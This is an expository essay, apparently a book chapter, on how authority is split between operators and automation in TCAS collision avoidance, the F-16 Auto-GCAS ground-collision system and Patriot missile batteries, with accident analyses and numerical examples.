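Suppose two airliners fly straight at each other at 36,000 feet, each at 480 knots, so that they close at 16 nautical miles a minute. At this height, the collision warning system issues a traffic advisory 48 seconds before they would meet and an instruction to climb or descend at 35 seconds, according to the German air accident investigators' report on the 2002 collision, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Both crews get the traffic advisory when they are 12.8 miles apart. Thirteen seconds later, at 9.3 miles, one crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend".

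The design assumes that each pilot begins the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, which leaves 30. She accelerates up or down at a quarter of the strength of gravity, so she needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. By the time the aircraft pass, her height has changed by:

25 × (30 − 3.1 ÷ 2) ≈ 710 feet

If both pilots respond, the aircraft pass about 1,420 feet apart. If only one does, the gap is 710 feet. If both climb or both descend at the same rate, they gain no separation.

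Each further second of delay reduces the pilot's change in height by 25 feet. A pilot who spent another 15 seconds checking with the controller would change her height by only about 335 feet.

A pilot can recognise and obey an instruction in five seconds, but can hardly judge in that time whether it is right. Airlines and regulators therefore have to decide beforehand whether pilots should follow it. This delegates the decision in advance, though the pilot still carries out the action.

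FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, though TCAS itself would cause some of those that remained. The estimate depends on pilots responding as the designers expect.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona at night, while a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots flew north from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany.

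A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations and trying to arrange the landing of a delayed Airbus, but the telephone line to its airport had failed. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual alert that would have appeared on his screen about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own alarm had gone off, telephoned him eleven times but could not get through.

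He noticed the danger with 43 seconds left. The table shows what each crew then heard and did.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Flying level | Controller: descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain begins to descend | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the pilot is already starting to descend |
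| 29 | Descending | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent"; the captain complies | Descending |
| 13 | Crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio | Descending |
| 8 | Descending | TCAS: "increase climb"; the descent continues |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second call interrupted the discussion, and he then told them the Boeing was to their right when it was to their left.

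The controller did not know about either advisory. He saw the Tupolev descending, thought he had solved the problem, and turned back to the Airbus. He missed the Boeing crew's radio report. His radar refreshed only every 12 seconds, so it did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Each aircraft descended about 1,100 feet before they collided. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below it. The Tupolev was obeying the controller, and it would also have passed safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the aircraft as far apart as the rules required, but the crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed him or both had followed TCAS.

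### Why the captain obeyed the controller

BFU suggests that the captain may have had high expectations of air traffic control, may have had reservations about TCAS, or may not have known that it normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. The investigators could not determine which applied. The pilots had studied TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator, and their airline knew of no earlier alert they had faced.

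The order of events probably mattered too. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. His instruction began 7 seconds before TCAS advised a climb, by which time the captain had decided to descend and the aircraft was responding.

TCAS could in principle have corrected for this by reversing its advisories and telling the Boeing to climb. But its designers had restricted reversals, because frequent ones would have made pilots trust it less. One condition required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. These two were descending so nearly together that they did not meet this condition.

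In a 2001 near miss over Japan, a controller's instruction had also conflicted with a TCAS advisory, and pilots had manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the advisory. After these two events, according to the FAA, engineers changed the software so that it could reverse its advisories more often when one aircraft follows another up or down. The standard for that software, version 7.1, was not approved until June 2008.

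### Giving the advisory precedence

The rules did not clearly tell the Tupolev crew whether to obey TCAS or the controller. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned pilots against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory. Another ICAO document described TCAS as an aid and left pilots "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. The airline's manual prohibited opposite manoeuvres, but it also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and listed the response to a "climb" advisory as a recommendation. A 1998 European leaflet told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, but the leaflet was not legally binding on either airline.

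Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories, whatever a controller told them before, during or after the advisory, unless complying would be too dangerous. In 2004, BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory. ICAO's present rule is similar. According to OPSGROUP, a network for flight operators, pilots must follow an advisory unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, prevents it. The European Union has had its own regulation on collision avoidance since 2011 and amended it in 2016.

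The BFU argues that TCAS should take precedence mainly because nobody has better information at that moment. TCAS recalculates the danger every second and coordinates with the other aircraft, while the controller may not know that an advisory exists. The BFU accepts that in principle the pilot should have the final decision, but points out that she has no better basis for it than TCAS provides.

The investigators also blamed the staffing in Zurich. With a second controller working, the aircraft might never have come close enough for an advisory. But with better staffing alone, the next crew whose controller contradicted an advisory would still have needed to know which to follow.

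Responsibility shifts along with authority. Under ICAO procedures, a controller is no longer responsible for keeping an aircraft clear of others once it leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation makes crews responsible for safe separation if they don't respond to an advisory. It also mentions fear of later FAA scrutiny as a reason crews might hesitate. Under these rules, a pilot worried about blame has more reason to follow an advisory than to override it.

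### How often pilots follow advisories

Many pilots still do not comply with resolution advisories. In *What's Going On Up There*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from a year of flights over the core of Europe, covering nine million flight hours. They classified only 38 per cent of advisories as followed, and another 58 per cent as either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, reports that opposite manoeuvres made up 34 per cent of the total in this study.

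Some of these pilots responded late rather than disobeying. Pilots were following a much larger share of advisories after 12 seconds, although almost a third of responses were still incorrect. At Überlingen, the Boeing took about 12 seconds to reach the required rate of descent. BFU judged its crew's response correct, but it might have been counted as a failure if measured earlier. Still, a pilot who is flying the wrong way after 12 seconds has used up about a third of the longest warning TCAS gives.

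A separate study put the share of advisories that pilots do not follow at only about 11 per cent. Much of the difference may be because it used pilots' reports, while the radar study tracked what aircraft did.

The radar study did not cover why pilots ignored advisories, but in the survey the most common reason appears to be that they could see the other aircraft. This accounted for more than 70 per cent of the advisories they ignored without a valid reason. It is understandable, because some of the rules in force in 2002 let crews disregard an advisory if they had identified the other aircraft and were sure they didn't need to manoeuvre. The Tupolev crew could also see the Boeing's lights, and their navigator thought it would pass beneath them. But BFU concluded that nobody could safely judge the Boeing's height or path by eye on a dark night. According to FlightGlobal, the pilots' federation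 IFALPA also warns that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on the TCAS display.

Training is another weakness. According to a summary of the survey, *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots practise advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude only about 30 per cent of the time. About 5 per cent of the pilots who had not followed an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

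*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* found that an average of 50 aircraft a day flew for longer than the rules allow in a mode that issues only traffic advisories. In that mode, pilots cannot receive a resolution advisory.

### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

Under the usual procedure, a pilot who receives an advisory disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand. Airbus offers a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot, so the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre while the pilot monitors it. The company presents this as an answer to the European compliance figures. According to the press report *Risks From In Flight Pilot Error Persist*, automatic manoeuvres were introduced partly out of concern that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

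If the pilot does nothing, an aircraft with this function climbs or descends to avoid the other aircraft instead of continuing towards it. This is close to veto mode, because the pilot has to take over to stop the manoeuvre, and it is a step towards the automatic ground avoidance in some fighter jets.

Automating the response to collision warnings may not fully solve the problem of non-compliance. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of runs. On average, though, they complied for 96.6 per cent of an advisory's duration, so most lapses must have been short. Training improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Automatic execution increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.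 That manoeuvre can look like a mistake because it first brings the two aircraft closer in altitude. Pilots may have intervened for that reason, especially if they had rarely practised it.

Airbus also has a function that reduces the number of resolution advisories in congested airspace. If it removes mainly unnecessary ones, pilots should have more reason to trust the rest.

### Where TCAS gives no instruction

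TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories near the ground, where an instruction to descend could be fatal. According to the Tupolev's manual, it gave only traffic advisories below 900 feet when the aircraft was descending and below 1,100 feet when it was climbing. However, the limit leaves crews without an instruction where aircraft converge on an airport.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport. The accident killed 67 people, according to Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but altitude limits prevented it from issuing a resolution advisory. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* describes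 this as one of many failures.

The helicopter had no integrated traffic alert system. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says the helicopter crew believed they had the airliner in sight, and a blocked radio transmission kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind it. At Überlingen, too, a crew relied on what they could see and a radio message did not get through.

*Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), by the American airline pilots' union ALPA, reports that the NTSB recommended moving new and existing aircraft to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, to give pilots faster and more accurate warnings. In December 2025, the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to expand the use of equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast.

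The version of ACAS X for helicopters, ACAS Xr, was still in development in January 2026. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (NTSB, 2026) reports that fitting it to the helicopter reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than half in the agency's simulations, without any change to the altitudes at which the airliner's TCAS stops giving instructions.

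## Fighter jets that pull up by themselves: how pilots came to accept it

An airliner's collision warning system relies on pilots to fly the avoidance manoeuvre, and many do not comply. Most of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that can act without the pilot, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). If the jet is about to hit the ground, Auto-GCAS takes control, rolls the jet upright, pulls it out of the dive and returns control to the pilot. Engineers began work on it in the 1980s, and it entered service in 2014. Pilots strongly opposed it during development. Its designers persuaded test pilots to accept it largely by delaying its intervention until after a pilot aware of the danger would have pulled up.

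The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have blacked out in a tight turn, lost track of which way is up, or been concentrating on a target. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force, and its page *Auto GCAS* attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) gives the same share of deaths but attributes about half of F-16 losses to these crashes.

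### How the system decides when to pull up

According to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, the computer uses the jet's navigation system to locate the jet on a digital terrain map. It projects the jet's path across the map, builds a profile of the ground nearby, and compares the path with the profile.

The computer also has to predict the recovery, because a jet still well above the ground may already be too low to pull out of its dive. The computer calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts the moment this predicted path touches the terrain profile.

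The computer starts the recovery early to allow for errors in the map, the sensors and its own prediction, but it should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the jet could still clear the ground.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30° towards flat ground at 800 feet a second (about 545 mph), so that it loses 400 feet of height every second. Assume that it needs one second to roll upright, which costs 400 feet. In a 5 g pull, roughly 1 g supports the jet's weight and the other 4 g bend its path upwards. With g at 32.2 feet per second squared, the pull-up costs about:

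speed² ÷ (4 × g) × (1 − cos 30°) = 800² ÷ 128.8 × 0.134 ≈ 670 feet

The whole recovery therefore takes 1,070 feet.

| Height above ground | Time left to start a recovery | What this height means |
|---|---|---|
| 1,870 feet | 2.0 seconds | Latest useful warning for a pilot who needs 2 seconds to react |
| 1,670 feet | 1.5 seconds | Earliest acceptable automatic recovery |
| 1,070 feet | None | A recovery started here just misses the ground |

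If the system starts the recovery at 1,670 feet, the jet levels out 600 feet above the ground. Below 1,070 feet, it can't pull up in time, although it is still 2.7 seconds from impact.

Earlier efforts to define a nuisance used height above the ground instead of time. A system with a fixed limit of 1,000 feet would act too late in this dive and would also interrupt every pilot flying safely level at 500 feet.

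### Why pilots objected

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of Air Force slides published by an Australian society of air safety investigators, records "fierce resistance from the pilot community" even though the system might save lives. Pilots objected partly because they dive at targets and fly low over hills on purpose, and a jet that pulled up too early could ruin an attack. Engineers call this a nuisance activation, an automatic intervention when the pilot has the situation under control. It is worse than a false alarm because the pilot loses control of the aircraft as well as her concentration.

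Pilots had also used earlier systems that only gave warnings. These gave so many unnecessary warnings that some pilots turned them off, the kind of disuse that Parasuraman and Riley trace to false alarms. A 2005–06 study for the US Defense Department found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite many new ground warning systems. Even a good warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may pull the wrong way.

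Professional identity was harder for engineers to address. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with the system. They learned that some people in the Air Force believed that "CFIT (controlled flight into terrain) weeds out the weak". On this view, good pilots don't crash, so they don't need the system.

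Nearly every test pilot mentioned a colleague who had died in such a crash. But several said the system would benefit other pilots without mentioning that it might save their own lives. A pilot who thinks this way may trust the system completely and still leave it off out of self-confidence, as in Lee and Moray's model.

In the interviews, test pilots also said they expected younger colleagues, who had grown up with video games, to accept the system more readily than older ones, some of whom now decided whether to buy it. Koltai and colleagues did not measure whether acceptance differed by age.

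Rumours that the system didn't work made matters worse. In fact, none of the jets that had crashed carried it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had flown with a different system. The Air Force had given different systems similar names, so the failures of one could easily damage the reputation of another.

### Why it took thirty years

Technical limits, low priority and a lack of money delayed the system, along with pilots' resistance. The first version, in 1984, worked in only a limited range of flight conditions and used a radar altimeter to judge how close the ground was. Engineers added the digital terrain map between 1990 and 1992. Until 1997, according to Niedober and colleagues, the Air Force used the system only to support other tests. American funding had run out by 1996, so the team had to look abroad for a partner. Sweden joined, and in 1998 the team tested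 a version that worked across the jet's full range of flight conditions.

Combat equipment usually got funding before safety equipment. Supporters of the system therefore presented it as both, since a jet that does not crash is still available to fight. Test pilots also told Koltai and colleagues that they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did.

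The turning point came in 2003, when the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. The 2005–06 study concluded that fighters could meet this target only with Auto-GCAS. According to Air Combat Command, Mapes, who wrote the study, calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. Senior officials adopted the system on budget grounds, after decades of pilots' deaths had not led to its adoption. Their decision did not show that ordinary F-16 pilots wanted it.

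### Three priorities in order

The designers of Auto-GCAS gave first priority to not harming the pilot or aircraft, second to not impeding the pilot, and third to avoiding a collision. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and it can't prevent crashes when it is off. Pilots can also override it in flight.

The team ran flight tests in 1997 to find out what would impede a pilot. Pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The 1.5-second limit came from these results. Engineers call the time between that limit and the last possible recovery the "nuisance budget".

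The tests also showed that pilots wanted an aggressive recovery. A gentle pull-up needs more height, so it has to start earlier, when an alert pilot would still be flying as she intended. The system rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g, as pilots learn to do themselves, and this familiarity increased the test pilots' trust.

A warning late enough to meet the 1.5-second limit doesn't give pilots enough time to react reliably. Earlier research had found that even a pilot who knows what is happening needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. In the example, the warning would have to sound at 1,870 feet to give the pilot those 2 seconds, half a second earlier than the limit allows. If it sounded at 1,670 feet, which meets the limit, she would start her recovery at 870 feet and crash. Niedober and colleagues conclude that only automating the recovery, which removes the pilot's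 reaction time, could eliminate nuisance warnings.

Requiring the pilot's consent before the jet pulled up would fail for the same reason, so pilots who wanted no false alarms had to accept that it would pull up by itself.

### Why acting late eases the conflict

Because the margin is so short, the system rarely interferes with what the pilot is trying to do. A pilot who sees the ground coming will normally have pulled up already. If she hasn't, she is probably unconscious, disoriented or unaware of the danger. The system does not have to assess her condition, because it can use her failure to pull up as evidence that she needs help.

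Because Auto-GCAS acts late, the pilot also gives up less control. She can dive as steeply and as low as she likes until the last 1.5 seconds, when she can do little but pull up or crash. In the laboratory, by contrast, forced handovers took tasks away from Army aviators who could still do them. A pilot who leaves Auto-GCAS on delegates one decision in advance, and she would nearly always make the same decision herself if she could.

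The automatic recovery can still conflict with what a pilot wants to do. A pilot under fire might deliberately wait until she has only one second left to pull up, and would find the recovery a nuisance. The time limit comes from test flights, not combat. She might also know that the map is wrong. The override is meant for such cases, but she can hardly use it before the recovery starts, so in practice it lets her interrupt the manoeuvre rather than prevent it.

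Recovering this late leaves a thin margin for error. The margin is 600 feet in the 30° dive, but in a 5° dive at the same speed the jet loses only 70 feet a second, so 1.5 seconds leaves just over 100 feet. A modest error in the map or the jet's position could use that up. If the recovery goes wrong, the pilot has no time to try another.

Starting the pull-up 3 seconds before the last possible moment would double the margin in the 30° dive to 1,200 feet. But the system would then take over at 2,270 feet, where many alert pilots would still be in control of the dive. The designers chose the later start and aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. An earlier start would have prevented fewer crashes if it had led pilots to switch the system off.

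### What test pilots and engineers thought

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that avoiding false alarms did the most to build test pilots' trust, and that the system's reliability in tests also helped.

Researchers asked the test pilots to choose the highest level of automation they would accept in Auto-GCAS on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. Nearly two thirds chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then always tells the person. Among 15 engineers who had worked on the system, 80 per cent chose level seven themselves. The engineers also most often guessed that pilots would choose level seven.

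Niedober and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the engineers understood what pilots needed. The two groups also respected each other. Some pilots said that even before flying with the system, they trusted it more because they thought its developers were competent.

Eleven of the test pilots marked on a graph how their trust in the system had changed relative to what it could do. They generally began by trusting it too little and ended slightly below the right level. Pilots and engineers described this remaining caution as "healthy skepticism", which their training encourages. These are the pilots' own estimates, so they cannot show that their trust was well calibrated.

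The test pilots were also an unusual group. All 15 had flown with the system at least once, and half had worked with it for at least two and a half years. Those with the least exposure accepted the lowest levels of automation. Experience may make pilots more accepting, but pilots who already liked the system may also have been more willing to keep working on it. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of participants may have made the results too positive.

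### The risk of relying on it too much

Three of the 15 test pilots said the system would change how pilots fly, and one reported being more comfortable flying low with it. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they always had. If some go lower because they expect the jet to save them, they lose part of the safety the system adds, which Parasuraman and Riley would call misuse.

The dispute over the display shows how hard this is to prevent. As a jet approaches the limit, two arrowheads called chevrons move towards each other on the transparent screen in front of the pilot, and they meet when the automatic recovery begins. Supporters argued that chevrons help pilots anticipate the recovery and pull up before it starts. Critics feared that pilots would use them to judge how much lower they could fly.

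Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who assessed it for operational use wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggest settling the question in a simulator, by giving only some pilots the chevrons and comparing how low each group flies. Unlike interviews, this would measure behaviour directly.

### Evidence from pilots in service

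After the system entered service, researchers surveyed 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots online. Trust was associated with human factors, what pilots had learned about the system, and the situation. About 12 per cent, or roughly 17 pilots, had experienced an activation. The rest had formed their opinions without one, perhaps from briefings, colleagues' stories or uneventful flights. Because the system should almost never act, uneventful flights are useful evidence that it does not interfere, but they provide little evidence of how well it recovers a jet.

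Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017, *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of field research on the system. The Air Force had planned a four-year study to track how pilots' trust developed and record their concerns (Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*). Lyons, who worked on the research, told Giardina (2016, *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust*) that, in his view, pilots initially disliked the idea of a system that took full control. According to the article, they had learned to appreciate it. Lyons also said that the system "does not interfere very often", which suggests that nuisance activations are rare but do happen.

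What pilots say about trust in surveys and interviews may not match how much they rely on the system. A pilot may praise it but switch it off before a low-level exercise, or fly lower than she admits. Flight recordings from before and after the system's introduction would be better evidence of both behaviors. It is also unclear why attitudes improved. Over the same few years, pilots gained experience and heard about colleagues the system had saved, and the group may have come to include more young people. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot use interviews to separate these influences from the effect of the system's late intervention.

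### Counting the pilots saved

The number of pilots saved, which depends less on opinion, stood at four in 2016. AFRL later reported 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin now credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated these figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

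About 17 pilots in the survey had experienced an activation, which is more than all the F-16 pilots saved in over a decade, so some of these activations were not confirmed saves. They may have been nuisance activations, or ones where the pilot would have recovered without help. Published counts of saves do not show how often either happens.

Investigators also have to judge what would have happened without the system. This is easy if the pilot was unconscious, as with an Arizona student whose F-16 began to recover before he regained consciousness. It is harder with the F-22, a stealth fighter with a different version of the system that keeps the jet above a minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

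Both accept the case in Alaska in June 2020. A disoriented pilot was flying upside down in cloud at about 600 mph, with the nose dropping, when the system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level. The jet was about 2,600 feet above the ground when it recovered. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot pulled up himself 1,430 feet above the sea. The Safety Center counts this as a save because he had not realised how low he was. By that standard, some ordinary warnings would also count as saves.

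Air forces now ask for the system. In September 2026, the US Navy was preparing to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Taiwan's air force pressed for faster installation after an F-16 without the system disappeared on a night flight in January 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The pilot had reported a computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so they need new wiring, structural work and a special computer before software can fly the recovery. This work may not be finished until 2028.

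## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: taking control back after an accident

The US military took back authority from its Patriot missile batteries after accidents, whereas F-16 pilots gradually accepted a system that acts without them. The Army entered the 2003 invasion of Iraq with rules and training that encouraged Patriot crews to let the computer decide. Within two weeks, Patriot missiles had destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. After the first loss, commanders added a manual step before any launch. This did not prevent the second loss, and the Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own.

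### Consent and veto in the same control station

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches the aircraft and missiles that the radar detects. The computer follows each object as a "track" and classifies it. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force command has overall control of their fire.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the system's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer needs an operator's consent to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

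Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to begin, its computer controlled most of the battle. That suited a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly objects to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and identification is much harder.

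Hawley took part in studies of Patriot before it entered service in 1984. The studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules were "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. In its early guidance, the Army therefore told units not to use the mode. It stayed in the software because it was already available and might help in some Cold War emergencies. Once it was on, operators could do little to influence an engagement except stop it.

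### How 1991 made automatic mode normal

From 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to defend against short-range ballistic missiles, such as the Scuds Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley says these engagements were too complex and too fast for a person to control each step, so crews switched to automatic. US weapons rules later included an exception for attacks of this kind. Crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army left the war with great confidence in the system.

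Patriot's record was weaker than that confidence implied. Outside experts disputed how many Scuds it had stopped. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts how one Scud hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers after a timing error kept a battery from intercepting it. The error grew as the computer ran without a restart. Technicians already had a correction but had not prioritized it, because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been poor evidence that the computer could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft.

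In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning against this reliance on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the Army's system and training developers. The Army reduced its crews' experience and training. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default and noted that crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile.

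Crews also lost some of the skills they would need to overrule the computer. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had become less aware of other air traffic because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Hawley's review of how the Army had handled human factors in the system, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), describes a culture of "trusting the system without question."

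The Army had delegated authority in advance for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 Patriot faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. But it had so few real targets that these two errors made up a large share of its engagements.

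### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft was beginning its descent when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on the screen. It indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

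British investigators concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot computer also defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, based on weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado matched the definition. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. They also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

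A person probably approved the shot at the Tornado. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement with a misidentified track. They do not say which incidents, but in the British account the crew launched the missile, which suggests that the Tornado was one of them. If so, requiring an operator's approval gave no protection, because the crew had little information except what the computer displayed and had learned to believe it.

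The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says less than 10 seconds. They may be measuring from different moments, such as the first detection and the final classification, but neither explains the figure. The difference affects how far the crew could have prevented the accident, because the British investigators thought that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew could have spent part of a minute waiting, but less than 10 seconds would have left almost no time to gather more evidence. Waiting would also have seemed dangerous to a crew who thought a missile was coming at them.

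### A second look before firing

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented any launch until someone returned them to ready.

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery because its radar had locked on to his jet and he mistook it for an enemy battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot's computers reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding explains that Patriot radars positioned close together could generate such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

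The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries prepared in case he decided to fire. But they were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker. There was no missile to find, but a US Navy F/A-18 was nearby. The interceptor destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

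The table shows how the two settings combine once the computer has identified a target.

| Patriot's mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launches if an operator approves |
| Automatic | No launch | Launches unless an operator stops it |

Standby held back the shot and gave commanders time for their second look, but the trouble came when they needed to end it. In semi-automatic mode, readying a launcher would only have made it possible to fire, but in automatic mode it also gave permission to fire at whatever target the computer had already chosen. Hawley says the tactical director either did not know this or did not remember it under pressure.

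The operator at the chemical works could make the same mistake. Suppose she fears the valve will close when it shouldn't, so she cuts the power to its motor but leaves the controller on automatic. If an alarm then sounds and she restores the power to be ready, the valve shuts before she has decided whether to close it.

Switching the batteries to semi-automatic would have separated the preparations for firing from the decision to fire, but Hawley considers that mode too slow for ballistic missiles because it leaves too much of the engagement to the crew. Commanders apparently wanted the computer to track and aim quickly while a person decided whether to fire, but neither of Patriot's modes offered that combination.

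The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Like standby, it prevents automatic shots, but an operator now approves a particular target instead of readying a piece of equipment.

Weapon Safe would have stopped the accidental order on 2 April, though perhaps not the shootdown. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had identified the F/A-18 as an incoming missile. The tactical director could have taken their agreement as confirmation, although radar interference may have misled both batteries. A second check is most useful when it uses a different source of evidence, which is why the German reactor standard calls for physically different measurements of the same accident.

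### The Air Force withholds permission

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot.

Hawley judged it impractical for crews to send a request to the Air Force before firing at ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time. Suppose a battery has 60 seconds in which to launch, and its crew needs 40 to check the track and fire. If the request takes another 30, the interceptor launches 10 seconds too late. Hawley thought that requiring the request in effect took Patriot out of the war.

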